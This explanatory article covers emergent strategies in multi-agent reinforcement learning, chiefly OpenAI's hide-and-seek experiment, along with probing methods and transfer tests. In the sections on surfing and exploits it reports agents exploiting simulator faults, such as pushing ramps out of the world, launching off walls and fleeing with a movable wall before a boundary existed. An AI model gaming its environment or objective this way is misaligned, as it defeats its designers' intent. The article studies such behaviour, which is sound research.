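# Blocking, Hiding and Tool Use in Multi-Agent Play: What Agents Learned and Whether They Can Reuse It

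## How agents learn from play, and how to test what they have learned

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared, usually simulated, world. Some of its best-known experiments, most of them from 2018 to 2021, used children's games and simple sports such as hide-and-seek, capture the flag, sumo wrestling and football. The programs learned to barricade doors, hide behind objects, block an opponent's path and drag ramps to walls. Researchers call such behaviour emergent because nobody programmed or demonstrated it.

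Blocking, hiding, chasing and using a tool are interaction concepts, defined mainly by how agents and objects affect each other rather than by how they look. A box in a doorway blocks only if someone would otherwise come through. A program that barricades a door may have learned something about that relation, or it may have learned a much narrower habit that has the same effect in one game. To tell which, we need to know something about how these programs learn and be careful about which conclusions each test supports.

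### A chase as a learning problem

*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two simulated drones, one to pursue and the other to evade, in a closed arena six metres by six and three metres high. The program that steers each drone is an agent, meaning that it observes a simulated world and chooses actions in it. At each time step the agent receives an observation, which here contains its own position, orientation, speed and recent commands, along with the opponent's recent states. When the opponent is outside the drone's cone of view or behind an obstacle, a filler value replaces its state. The agent then chooses an action, here four numbers that set the thrust and three rates of rotation. The simulator moves both drones and gives each agent a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Here the reward depends mainly on the distance between the drones, with the pursuer gaining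 when they are close and the evader when they are far apart. Whenever the evader is out of the pursuer's view, the simulator uses the maximum distance instead of the real one.

The policy is the learned function from an agent's observations and memory to its actions. In all the experiments that matter here it is a neural network, and training consists of adjusting the network's parameters. The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, which Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, writes as the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

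G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is one point for a capture three steps from now, the current return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A pursuer that cuts a corner therefore gets credit for that move even though the capture comes later.

Returns vary with luck, so most methods also learn a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state if it keeps following its current policy. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking that action minus the value of the state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This strengthens any behavior that preceded a higher return than usual, without referring specifically to chasing or blocking.

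A separate network, the critic, often estimates the value function. In the hide-and-seek experiment, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), the critic had access to the complete state of the game during training, while the policy network worked only from what its own agent could observe and remember. The critic may well have accurately represented who was hidden from whom, but the agent could not use that information when acting. The tests below therefore have to examine the policy network to find the concepts behind the agent's behaviour.

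Agents need memory to keep track of an evader that disappears from the observation behind a pillar. The drone agents receive a short window of past states. The hide-and-seek agents have a recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers from each time step to the next and updates them with every new observation. Such a network can in principle retain where an opponent was last seen, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained network does.

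### Self-play and the autocurriculum

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent has little left to learn once it wins every time. Self-play avoids this by training the agent against copies or past versions of itself, which is how *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the term. In a chase, where the two roles differ, researchers keep past versions of both the pursuer and the evader and train each role against the other, so the opponent is never far too strong or far too weak. Researchers have since applied the idea well beyond games in which agents have bodies. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) presents a method for training the reasoning of language models in which the evader does best exactly where the pursuer has most to learn.

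Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, named the resulting process an autocurriculum. It is a sequence of challenges that the learners generate themselves, because each one's improvement changes the problem the other has to solve. A challenge here is a change in how well a policy does relative to its alternatives. They illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A lone player who wants to surround as much territory as possible puts stones along the edge of the board and has nothing more to learn. When an opponent's stones get in the way, the same goal poses problems that have occupied people for millennia.

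A small experiment from 1994 makes the mechanism easy to follow step by step. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved small steering programs by selection and recombination, without neural networks or reinforcement learning. A program's score was the share of time it spent not being "it". In one run, both players moved at the same speed. Among the early random programs, those that never steered did quite well as evaders, since a pursuer who starts behind a straight runner of equal speed cannot close the gap. Pursuers that looped or stumbled around survived by catching aimless opponents. Then some programs evolved a better way to evade, going straight if the pursuer was behind and otherwise turning. Pursuers eliminated the remaining poor evaders, leaving a population that the best pursuers could not catch. Several styles of pursuit still developed, but none could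 overcome the advantage that equal speed gave the evaders. In his other runs, Reynolds made the pursuer 25% faster.

So an autocurriculum can run out. It can also cycle when strategies beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) describes such a loop between attackers and defenders: flanking attacks force the defenders to spread out, spreading out leaves them open to an attack in tandem, and countering that attack requires them to concentrate. When one side stopped adapting, the other side's development soon stalled. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone chase like that of Tang and colleagues, the pursuer and evader also went through repeated periods of adaptation and counter-adaptation.

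Circling often goes with forgetting, since a new version trained only against the latest opponent may lose to an old one. Tang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing opponents. When the newest pursuer faced only the newest evader, policies oscillated and lost earlier skills. Drawing opponents at random from a pool of past versions steadied the training, and choosing them by past win rates made it more efficient. A long series of strategies during training therefore does not show that the skills accumulated, because the final network may have lost some of them.

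### Four ways a concept can be given

Reports of emergent behaviour often stress that nobody gave the agents the concept in question. Checking this claim in each case means examining the reward, the observations, the action set and the description of the goal, because the concept can enter through any of them.

The obvious way to tell which behaviors came directly from the designers is to check the reward. The drone pursuer earns more when the evader is close and in view, so the designers directly rewarded following and watching, but not the baiting that Tang and colleagues also report. In hide-and-seek, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 when any is seen. This rewards hiding directly, but not barricading a door, because no part of the reward depends on boxes or doors.

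The information an agent receives can solve much of a problem before learning begins. Reynolds's programs received the opponent's position in coordinates centred on their own vehicle and aligned with its heading. Because their world had no momentum, ideal pursuit amounted to turning toward that position. The hide-and-seek agents receive the positions, velocities and sizes of objects as numbers, and the network processes all boxes with one shared function because the designers sorted the objects into types. The agents therefore have to learn what boxes are useful for, but not that boxes exist.

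The hide-and-seek agents' action set includes one action that grabs the nearest object in front of them and another that locks it, after which only their own team can unlock it. A single command therefore creates an obstacle that the opponent cannot move, which is an important part of a barricade. The agents still had to learn where to put the box and when to lock it.

The goal description matters for agents that train on many different games and receive a new description with each one. If the description contains a term for seeing or holding something, the agent receives that concept as a labelled input. Agents that play only one game usually get no goal description, so this check is quick for them.

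Whether agents were given a concept or learned it can differ between concepts and between games. The hide-and-seek agents, for example, were given hiding and half of what a barricade needs, but not the idea of closing a doorway.

### Five grades of evidence

"Concept" needs a testable definition. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero, defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who knows what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds. Schut and colleagues tested a concept by transferring it to another agent and checking whether it helped that agent with a task. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition and makes it easier to measure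 by treating a concept as a function that assigns each state of the game, or each part of a state, to one of a fixed set of classes. Blocking could then be a function that takes a doorway and returns "blocked" or "open".

A researcher can write that function in a few lines, since the simulator holds the full state. The question is whether the agent's network contains anything that corresponds to it, and what the agent can do with it. Evidence on this comes in five grades:

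1. The behaviour occurs. Hiders push boxes into doorways.
2. It persists in changed situations. They still do so when the doors are elsewhere or the boxes have another shape.
3. The property can be read from the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it runs. From these alone, a simple classifier can tell whether a doorway is blocked.
4. Changing the activations changes the behaviour. Shift them toward "blocked" while the door is open, and the hider leaves the box where it is.
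5. The knowledge speeds or enables a new task. An agent that learned to barricade doors learns faster to keep rolling balls out of a goal.

It is tempting to read the list as a ladder on which each rung guarantees the next. None does.

If hiders always trained with the door in the same corner, a policy of pushing the nearest box into that corner would barricade the door perfectly but fail when the door moved. Researchers will not detect this from summary numbers. Baker and colleagues point out that the reward can leave it unclear whether both sides are improving or neither is, and that a measure of how far boxes moved omits the direction.

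A policy that copes with moved doors may still have no internal variable for blocking. It could simply push boxes toward any gap between two walls, which would work for every new door even if the network didn't distinguish a box that keeps a seeker out from one that fills a harmless niche. Tang and colleagues' drones flew on physical hardware with no further training, despite sensor noise and real air. This is solid evidence that the behaviour persists, but it doesn't show what the networks encode, and the drones were still playing the same chase game.

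A classifier may be able to predict "blocked" from an agent's activations even if the agent doesn't use that information, because the observation already includes the positions of boxes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments on language models that support this. In one, researchers removed properties that had been easy to predict from the activations, and performance did not necessarily drop much. In another, a classifier recovered a property that had been of no use in the model's own training task.

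An intervention, which changes the activations, can test whether the agent uses the signal in the current task. If the hider abandons its box after the change, the signal helps to drive barricading in hide-and-seek. But the signal may affect only that routine, and the agent could then be no better prepared for the rolling balls than an untrained one. Baker and colleagues found mixed results when they moved their agents to new tasks, and suspected that the learned skills were too entangled to reuse.

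Success on a new task also does not prove that an agent has a reusable representation of blocking. The agent may learn goalkeeping faster because it can already steer and tell objects apart. Baker and colleagues similarly conjectured that where earlier training helped their agents, it had probably supplied useful features of the scene rather than skills. To establish a reusable representation of blocking, an experimenter would have to find the encoding, show that it affects behaviour, and show that it also affects behaviour in a task other than the one that produced it.

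### Reading a property from activations

The classifier for reading activations is called a probe, and the usual kind is linear. For each class k it computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights, one per activation, that the probe has learned for that class. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. The class with the highest score is the probe's answer. With two activations, g = (2, −1), and weights (1, 0.5) for "blocked" and (−1, 1) for "open", the scores are 1.5 and −3, and the probe answers "blocked". Real networks have hundreds or thousands of activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

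To train a probe, a researcher runs the finished agent through many games without changing it, stores its activations, and uses the simulator to label each state. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on some of the games and tests them on the rest. Bush and colleagues did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using 3,000 games for fitting and 1,000 for testing. One concept they probed for was the direction in which the agent would next push a box off a given square. No observation contains this direction, because it depends on what the agent does later. Their smallest probes had only 160 weights, which gave them little capacity to compute the answer themselves.

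The main difficulty with probes is that a high score may reflect the probe's own learning, or information that any network would preserve. Three comparisons help check for these problems.

One useful comparison is with a probe on the raw observations. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the network has added nothing that the test can detect. Bush and colleagues made this comparison, and the probes on activations did far better.

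Another baseline is a probe on an untrained network of the same design, with random parameters. A linear probe can fail on the raw observations merely because the property is a slightly complicated function of them, and even a random network transforms its inputs in ways that make some such functions easier to decode. Belinkov notes that random features often carry a good deal of decodable information, so only the trained network's margin over the untrained one is a sign of learning.

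The remaining comparison is the control task from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They probed a language model for parts of speech, then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

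| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the neural network probe is nearly as good at memorising nonsense, so its 97.3% score is much weaker evidence about the language model. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they miss whatever a network encodes in a more complicated way.

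Control tasks remain a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internals of AI systems, still presents them as the answer to misleading probe accuracy. Applying them to games is not straightforward, because a game state has no vocabulary, and Belinkov remarked that it was unclear how to extend the idea beyond single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does so for language models by giving all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning the same random label, which exposes a probe that merely detects position. In hide-and-seek, each patch of floor could be given a random label. If a probe predicts those labels as well as it predicts "blocked", it may only be reading where the hider stands.

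Even a well-controlled probe can look better than it is when the property is rare. Suppose a doorway is blocked in 50 of 1,000 states. A probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate, though it never detects a blocked doorway. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers within each class. This probe gets 0% of the blocked states and 100% of the open ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. A probe that gets 40 of the 50 blocked states and 855 of the 950 open ones right is clearly better. Its plain accuracy is lower, at 89.5%, but its balanced accuracy is 85%. Bush and colleagues had the same problem, since in most Sokoban games the agent never touches a large part of the board. They used a related measure, the macro F1 score, which also gives every class equal weight but penalises false alarms as well.

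## Barricades, ramps and box surfing in OpenAI's hide-and-seek

In 2019 Baker and six colleagues at OpenAI set up a game of hide-and-seek to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. Over nearly 500 million games, the hiders learned to build forts, the seekers learned to get into them, and each side then learned to counter the other's new strategies. The researchers reported the rules, the training method and several variants in which agents progressed less far, so readers can work out how much the agents had to discover for themselves.

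### The arena and the score

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a square arena with fixed walls and movable boxes and ramps. The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp. An agent moves by applying a force to itself and can grab and drag objects or lock them in place.

A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. At every step after that, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Teammates share the score, so two hidden hiders still lose a point when a seeker can see the third.

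Suppose the seekers have a hider in view for 30 of the 144 steps that count. The hiders gain 114 points for the other steps and lose 30, so they finish with 84 and the seekers with −84. If the hiders had never been seen, they would have finished with 144. Each step in view lowers the hiders' score by two points, because they lose a point instead of gaining one.

The only other term in the reward is a penalty for straying too far outside the play area. A hider that drags a box into a doorway and locks it there at step 50 receives no reward for doing so, and could not benefit until at least 47 steps later.

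### How a locked box earns credit

Whether training can reinforce such an early move depends partly on the discount factor γ, which Baker and colleagues set at 0.998. At step 50, a point scored at step 97 is worth 0.998⁴⁷, or about 0.91, and a point scored at the last step is worth 0.68. If the locked box keeps out a seeker who would otherwise have watched the hiders from step 150 to step 179, it saves 60 points, which are worth about 48 when discounted back to step 50. With a γ of 0.9, they would be worth about 0.0005, so locking the box would seem to bring almost no benefit.

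The discount only fixes how much a later reward should count. The training algorithm still has to connect that reward to one action among many, and here the critic does most of the work. At each step the algorithm computes a surprise, the difference between what the critic predicted and what it predicts one step later, plus any reward received in between:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

The estimated advantage of an action is a weighted sum of the surprises that follow it:

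A_t = δ_t + γλ δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

Baker and colleagues set λ to 0.95, so γλ is about 0.948 and a surprise 47 steps later counts for only 8% of its size. Early in training, the hider's lock therefore gets little credit for what happens after the seekers start moving. The critic gradually learns that games with a closed doorway tend to go well, and its estimate then jumps as soon as the door closes. If the estimate rises from 40 to 60 at step 50, the surprise at that step is 0.998 × 60 − 40, or about 19.9, and the lock gets credit immediately, even though no reward has arrived.

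Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses these advantages and limits how far a single update can change the probability of an action. The usual limit is 20%. If a policy locks a certain box with probability 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 in one update doesn't improve the training objective any further, so new behaviours develop over many updates.

The policy network converts each object or agent in view into a list of numbers called an embedding. A self-attention layer then updates each embedding with information from the others, weighted according to what the objects are and where they stand. The embedding of a box could, for example, reflect how close a ramp is. The network pools the results and passes them to a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, and a final layer determines how the agent moves and whether it grabs or locks objects. The input excludes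 anything behind the agent or behind an obstacle. The critic has the same kind of network, but its input includes what the agent can't see.

Self-attention makes it easier for the network to compute relations such as "this box is between me and the seeker", but it doesn't guarantee that training will make the network do so. It also seems unnecessary for the earlier strategies. *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), an OpenAI follow-up that used a smaller version of the game, averaged the embeddings instead, and its agents still learned to build barricades, climb them with ramps and hide the ramps.

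### Six strategies

At first the agents wandered aimlessly. The table shows how many games had been played when each later strategy appeared, and how it changed the statistics that Baker and colleagues tracked. Most of the counts are rounded. They come from the original article, OpenAI's account of it and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Games played | Main change in the statistics |
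|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | both | from early on | hiders' reward falls |
| Fort building | hiders | 25 million | boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | seekers | 100 million | ramps moved after preparation |
| Ramp defence | hiders | 110 million | ramps moved and locked during preparation |
| Box surfing | seekers | 380 million | boxes moved after preparation |
| Surf defence | hiders | 458 million | more boxes locked during preparation |

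Once seekers could chase, running away was no longer enough, because the whole team was penalized if even one hider was visible. The hiders had 96 steps without interference, and they learned to use them to push boxes into gaps and lock them in place. Seekers could not see or walk into the resulting fort, so what they had learned about chasing was now of little use.

The arena had contained ramps from the start, but seekers gained nothing by moving them while the hiders ran about in the open. Once the hiders built forts, ramps became worth moving, even though the objects and the reward stayed the same. This is the experiment's clearest example of what Leibo and colleagues call an autocurriculum, in which opponents' new behaviour creates a reason to learn something new. Another 75 million games passed before seekers regularly pushed a ramp against a fort, climbed it and dropped in.

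The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million more episodes. They already knew how to drag and lock objects during preparation, and now they also moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building the fort. In the smaller version, which has one room in a corner, they dragged the ramp inside and barricaded the doors.

At that point the researchers, who had not yet been surprised by anything, suspected that the game had run its course, according to Quanta Magazine. No new strategy appeared for about 270 million games. Then the seekers found a way to use the ramps that the hiders had locked in place, which could still be climbed. They brought a box to a locked ramp, walked up the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it across the arena to the fort. The hiders eventually responded by locking every unneeded box before they started building.

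In *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, Benson quotes Baker as saying that box surfing was probably the biggest surprise. OpenAI also admitted in its post that the researchers had not known their environment supported some of the strategies. This is good evidence that nobody designed surfing into the game, but weaker evidence of what the agents understood, because the researchers' surprise depends on what they had overlooked in their simulator.

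Each strategy makes sense as a reply to the one before, but simpler descriptions fit the hiders' last two moves as well as the idea that the agents were reasoning about each other's strategies. A hider that locks everything it isn't using will defeat both ramps and box surfing, without representing what a ramp does or how a seeker could ride a box.

Forts leave a similar ambiguity. Boxes block both sight and movement, so a fort nearly always hides the hiders and keeps seekers out at the same time. If Baker and colleagues had included glass walls, which block only movement, and curtains, which block only sight, the hiders' choices between them would have indicated whether the policy distinguished hiding from blocking.

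### What the designers supplied

The designers made hiding a goal and gave the agents separate encoders for boxes and ramps, as well as a lock that opponents cannot undo. *AgentGarten* (2026), which recreates the game with pretrained models, reports similar manoeuvres by agents that work from first-person images instead of a ready-made list of objects.

The lock makes barricades much easier. Without it, a seeker could pull the box out of the doorway, so a hider would have to hold the box there for the rest of the game or find a way to wedge it. The preparation phase also gives the hiders time to build undisturbed.

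The agents still had to discover that a gap in a wall matters, that a box can fill it, and that a fort has to be finished before step 96, because nothing in the reward or the action set indicates any of this. The seekers have a longer sequence to learn. They have to notice a ramp while the hiders are out of sight, drag it to a wall, line it up and walk up it, all while losing a point per step. A ramp in the wrong place gains them nothing. This is probably why ramp use took three times as many additional games as fort building.

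Teams also had to divide the work. In the smaller arena, the hiders learned who would block which door and who would fetch the ramp, and they passed boxes to each other when the boxes were far from the doors. They could not send each other messages, but the shared reward and the critic helped them coordinate during training.

### What emergence depended on

All six strategies appeared when team sizes, the number and shapes of boxes, and starting positions varied widely between episodes. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variety step by step, fewer strategies emerged. In the most uniform version, the agents got no further than the second strategy, fort building.

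One explanation is that variety makes lucky accidents more likely. A seeker that has never used a ramp will only discover that it is useful by happening to push one against a fort and climb it. If the ramp always starts far from where the hiders build, this may almost never happen. If positions vary, a few games will begin with the ramp almost in place, and the seekers can learn from those and extend the skill to harder cases. Variety may also force the network to learn something more general than a route to a particular corner. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects, since either one would lead to fewer strategies in a uniform game.

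Kanitscheider and Edwards found direct evidence that chance affects which strategies the agents learn. They enlarged the smaller arena from 6 to 9 metres, which makes accidental success with a ramp rarer, and trained at least eight separate runs in each condition. With boxes and ramps placed at random within the arena's rules, only 60% of the runs reached ramp use and only 25% reached ramp defence. The runs that didn't reach ramp use stopped at barricades, although they had the same rules and reward as the others.

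The researchers then added a teacher, a second learning program that chose where the boxes and the ramp would start. In one condition, they rewarded the teacher when two separately trained critics disagreed about how a game would go, a sign that there was still something to learn from it. All of these runs reached ramp use and 89% reached ramp defence. When they instead rewarded the teacher for the critic's prediction errors, every run reached both. So the agents in the runs that had stalled were probably capable of using ramps but had not come across the right situations often enough.

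In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result by restarting games in the middle. They explain the idea with a series of rock-paper-scissors rounds in which the first player scores only by winning all of them. With random play, the first player wins six rounds in a row once in 3⁶, or 729, attempts on average, and each further round triples that number. If a learner practises the last round first, then the last two, and so on, the experience it needs grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

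Using a ramp to get into a fort also takes several steps, and the seekers get no reward until all of them succeed. Chen and colleagues stored situations from earlier play and started new games from them, more often choosing those in which the value estimates were changing quickly or the two sides' estimates disagreed. While the agents were learning to build forts, the method tended to pick situations with hiders already inside the room. Later it more often picked those with a seeker close to the walls, where a ramp is useful. The agents went through all four strategies of the smaller arena with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed.

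In that arena, ramp defence is also the last strategy to emerge. Chen and colleagues treat it as a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The full game produced two more strategies because seekers had a route that the small arena lacked. How long an autocurriculum lasts therefore depends on what the designers left possible, knowingly or not.

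Progress also depended on batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update. At the two smallest sizes Baker and colleagues tried, 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached ramp defence within the games allotted. They did at 32,000 and above, where larger batches mainly saved time and had little effect on the number of games needed. With the default settings, a network of 1.6 million parameters took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the rounded counts in the table suggest. The network is tiny by today's standards, but training took so much computing because the agents needed so much experience. Baker told Benson that around 4,000 games ran in parallel for five days.

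The critic needed a full view of the game at this scale. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the agent itself could see, training never got past ramp use. This makes sense given how advantages are computed. A critic with the same view as a hider inside a fort cannot see a seeker bringing up a ramp outside, so its value estimate would drop only once the seeker was over the wall. It would then be hard to trace the loss back to a ramp that the hiders had left out during preparation.

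OpenAI also tested whether agents would find the same uses for objects without opponents. It used count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in before. In the simplest version, only the positions of the boxes counted, so agents earned reward directly for moving boxes to new places. These agents moved boxes around without apparent purpose and built nothing like a shelter. The comparison is based on observing the agents' behaviour, but it supports the view that agents learned to use the objects because they had opponents, since an incentive to move boxes was not enough.

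Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist, asked in Quanta Magazine whether work like this imitates evolution, which fits creatures to one niche, or the ability of humans and other higher animals to solve problems they have never met before. The way the agents discovered their strategies was closer to evolution. Ramp use spread through the policy over tens of millions of games, and it arrived sooner when the experimenters made useful accidents more frequent. No seeker worked out during a game that a ramp would get it over a wall. The finished network could still represent a general concept, because such a concept could also be learned in this way. Baker and colleagues tried to find out whether it did by giving the trained agents a set of new tasks.

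### Guarding food

Baker and colleagues also trained agents on variants of the game with food in the arena. In one variant, the hiders had to protect the food from the seekers, and they learned to trap the seekers with the boxes. The obvious solution would have been to build a fort around the food, as hiders elsewhere build one around themselves.

Trapping the seekers works equally well, since a barrier can keep them from the food whether it stands near the food or near them. The result shows that this kind of training can produce more than shelters, and that agents don't always put boxes around whatever needs protecting. It is consistent with agents having learned something fairly general about barriers. But the agents learned to trap seekers while training on this variant, where doing so earned reward, and a policy of simply surrounding seekers with boxes would produce the same behavior.

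A more telling experiment would take hiders that had only built forts for themselves and put them in the food game without further training. If they immediately trapped the seekers or fenced off the food, they would have applied blocking to a new purpose.

### Surfing, launching and running away

Box surfing is only possible because the simulator lets agents apply force to themselves whether or not they are on the ground. An agent standing on a box can grab it and then move itself, carrying the box along. Nobody could do this with a real box, so what the seekers had learned was true only of their simulated world.

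Surfing became one of the six strategies because it led to a counter-strategy and the researchers left it in. They also found similar behaviour that they regarded as exploits. Hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would slip through the outer wall and be gone for the rest of the game. Seekers discovered that they could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, as the technology site Packt Hub reported from OpenAI's list.

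Pushing a ramp out of the world achieves the same thing as locking it at the edge, only more thoroughly. The reward doesn't distinguish between the two, and researchers call one a strategy and the other an exploit because of how they intended the game to be played. The same applies to tool use. The training algorithm reinforces both climbing a ramp and exploiting a fault in the contact physics if they lead to a higher return.

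Early builds of the game had no boundary around the play area, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their makers. Hiders learned to exploit this by grabbing a movable wall during their head start and running backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

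Accounts differ on how common this was. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way. According to OpenAI's list, as reported by Packt Hub, hiders ran off with a box only in rare cases when there was no penalty. These accounts could both be true if hiders found the trick in only a few training runs but were unbeatable in those runs. OpenAI's version is probably more reliable on how often it happened, because *AI Finds A Way* draws on OpenAI's post and on one of the paper's own authors, Jeff Clune, who gave feedback on the original work but did not take part in it.

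A wall carried across an open plain blocks the seekers' view but, unlike a fort, doesn't keep them out. The fleeing hiders had learned to use an object for concealment alone, which we can rarely observe separately from blocking in the finished game. They were different agents from the fort builders, trained in a different version of the world, so this doesn't show that any single network distinguished the two uses. But the same reward could lead agents to learn either use of a box, depending on whether the arena had an edge.

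## What the hide-and-seek agents could reuse on new tasks

Baker and colleagues had seen their agents use boxes cleverly but had no good measure of what the agents had learned. They therefore fine-tuned the agents (trained them further) on five new tasks and compared their progress with that of agents that had never played hide-and-seek. Playing the game first helped a little on three of the tasks, but not on the one most like building a fort.

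### Why scores were not enough

The reward in hide-and-seek stays flat whether both teams improve equally or neither does. In Kanitscheider and Edwards's smaller version of the game, the reward instead swung so much that they could not use it to track the agents' skills. Hiders score less once the seekers learn to use ramps, even if the hiders have not forgotten any skills.

Ratings such as Elo and TrueSkill estimate an agent's strength from its results against many opponents, including its own earlier versions. They can show that a policy is getting stronger, but OpenAI pointed out that they don't show whether it has learned a new skill or improved an old one. A hider that locks its boxes a little sooner may gain as many points as one that has just learned to put the ramps out of reach.

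Counts of moved and locked objects are more informative about behaviour, and the researchers used them to tell the six strategies apart. But someone has to design each statistic, which requires knowing roughly what to look for, and this takes more work as the arena becomes more complex. These counts also describe behaviour only in hide-and-seek.

Transfer to new tasks offered a way to test what the agents had learned. An agent that has learned something general about boxes should learn a new task with boxes faster than one that has not.

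### Five tasks and two baselines

The new tasks used the same actions, observations and kinds of objects as the game. Three tested memory and two tested how well the agents handled objects.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Ability tested | Effect of playing hide-and-seek first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, then report how many went each way | Keeping track of unseen objects | Slightly worse than exploration |
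| Lock and Return | Find and lock a box in an arena with six rooms, then go back to the start | Remembering a place | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Remembering which boxes it has tried | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Placing objects precisely | Slightly better than both baselines |
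| Shelter Construction | Enclose a fixed cylinder with three long boxes and five cubic ones | Building a barrier | Same final reward as training from scratch, reached slightly later |

On four of the tasks, Baker and colleagues continued to train the whole network by reinforcement learning. They first gave new random parameters to the final layer of both the policy and the critic, and to a layer that rescales the activations. The agents therefore kept what the earlier layers had learned, but lost the connection between those layers and their actions.

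Object Counting worked differently. The agent could not move, and the researchers froze its policy network and trained only a new classifier, in effect a probe, to read the network's memory. If each box is equally likely to go left or right, a classifier that always answers "three each way" is correct 31% of the time (20 of 64 cases), so a good score has to be well above that.

One baseline was a network of the same design with random parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch on each new task. In Object Counting, they froze this network too. The comparison matters there because even a random network can preserve a good deal of information about its input.

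The agents in the other baseline trained with count-based exploration, which rewarded them for novelty instead of for hiding or seeking. Like the hide-and-seek agents, they had long experience of moving among boxes under the same physics, but they had no opponents. If the hide-and-seek agents outperform this baseline, competition has probably taught them something that experience with objects alone does not.

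How much explorers learn about objects depends on what the designers count as a new situation. When OpenAI defined a new situation by everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, instead of only the positions of boxes, the explorers did fewer interesting things with the objects, probably because an agent can reach countless new situations just by walking around or turning. OpenAI therefore expected competition to work better than exploration in larger worlds. The transfer results support this only modestly, since the explorers were slightly ahead on Object Counting and not far behind on the other tasks.

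### A shelter for someone else

OpenAI acknowledged that training on hide-and-seek had not drastically improved final performance or learning speed on the new tasks. The result on Shelter Construction is the most surprising, because hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games using boxes to hide.

In hide-and-seek, a hider usually builds a fort around itself and its teammates, but in Shelter Construction it has to enclose an object and can stay outside. A policy that only closes gaps around the agent would help little with this. The hiders would have had a head start if they could close gaps around anything, so their lack of any advantage is evidence that they had not learned this general skill in a form they could readily use.

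The shelter-building result is weaker evidence of reuse than it seems, because the task was easier to learn from scratch than fort building. At each step, the agent lost points for every straight line that still reached the cylinder from a set of positions on the outer wall. One well-placed box blocks some of these lines and raises the reward immediately, whereas a hider gets no reward until the preparation phase ends. An untrained agent can therefore learn from each box it places, which leaves less learning for earlier training to speed up. Rewarding only a completed shelter would be a better test, since an untrained agent would rarely complete one by accident.

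### Which part of training helped

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned policies saved during each of the six phases of hide-and-seek. Policies from later phases did better on Lock and Return and Sequential Lock, but there was no steady trend on Object Counting. On the two construction tasks, a policy saved during the running-and-chasing phase, before the agents used any tools, did about as well as later ones.

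Agents that had only learned to run and chase gained about as much on Construction from Blueprint as fort builders did, even though moving boxes to marked sites seems closer to fort building. The gain therefore probably came from more basic skills, such as steering or judging where objects are.

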